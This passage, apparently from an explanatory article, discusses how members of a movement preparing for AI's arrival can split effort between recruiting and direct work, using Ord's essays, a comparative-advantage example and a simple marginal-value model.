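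Neither rule determines how many people a community needs in each role. If everyone in a movement gave $15 a month and recruited full time, the movement would do almost no direct work. Giving half would avoid that, but if the next dollar for recruiting did twice as much good as the next dollar for direct work, moving money towards recruiting would do more good. The 50–50 split is most useful for someone who has no idea which is better, or doesn't trust herself to notice when that changes.

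### Who should do what

A community can mix roles without every member dividing her time in the same proportions. Ord recommends that somebody prepare for each plausible date of AI's arrival, but doesn't think each person has to prepare for all of them. Someone who can influence a law this year should carry on, and someone with a rare chance of reaching a senior government post in ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might arrive first.

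People also differ in what they do well. One commenter on Ord's 2014 essay said that an excellent AI researcher should do research and an excellent evangelist should build the movement. The choice is harder when one person is better at both. Suppose a new group needs one researcher and one recruiter. Ana would do 6 units of good as the researcher or 5 as the recruiter, and Ben would do 4 as the researcher or 1 as the recruiter. Although Ana is the better researcher, the two do more good in total if she recruits and Ben does the research (5 + 4 = 9) than if they swap jobs (6 + 1 = 7).

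The right choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. In the model with two equal periods and *P* at 0.8, one more recruiter would add about 2 units of expected work when 4 of the 100 people are recruiting, but only about 0.73 when 30 are. An ordinary member should therefore recruit in the first case and do direct work in the second. Someone three times as good at recruiting as her colleagues would still add about 2.2 units with 30 recruiting, so she should recruit unless she is also more than twice as good as they are at direct work.
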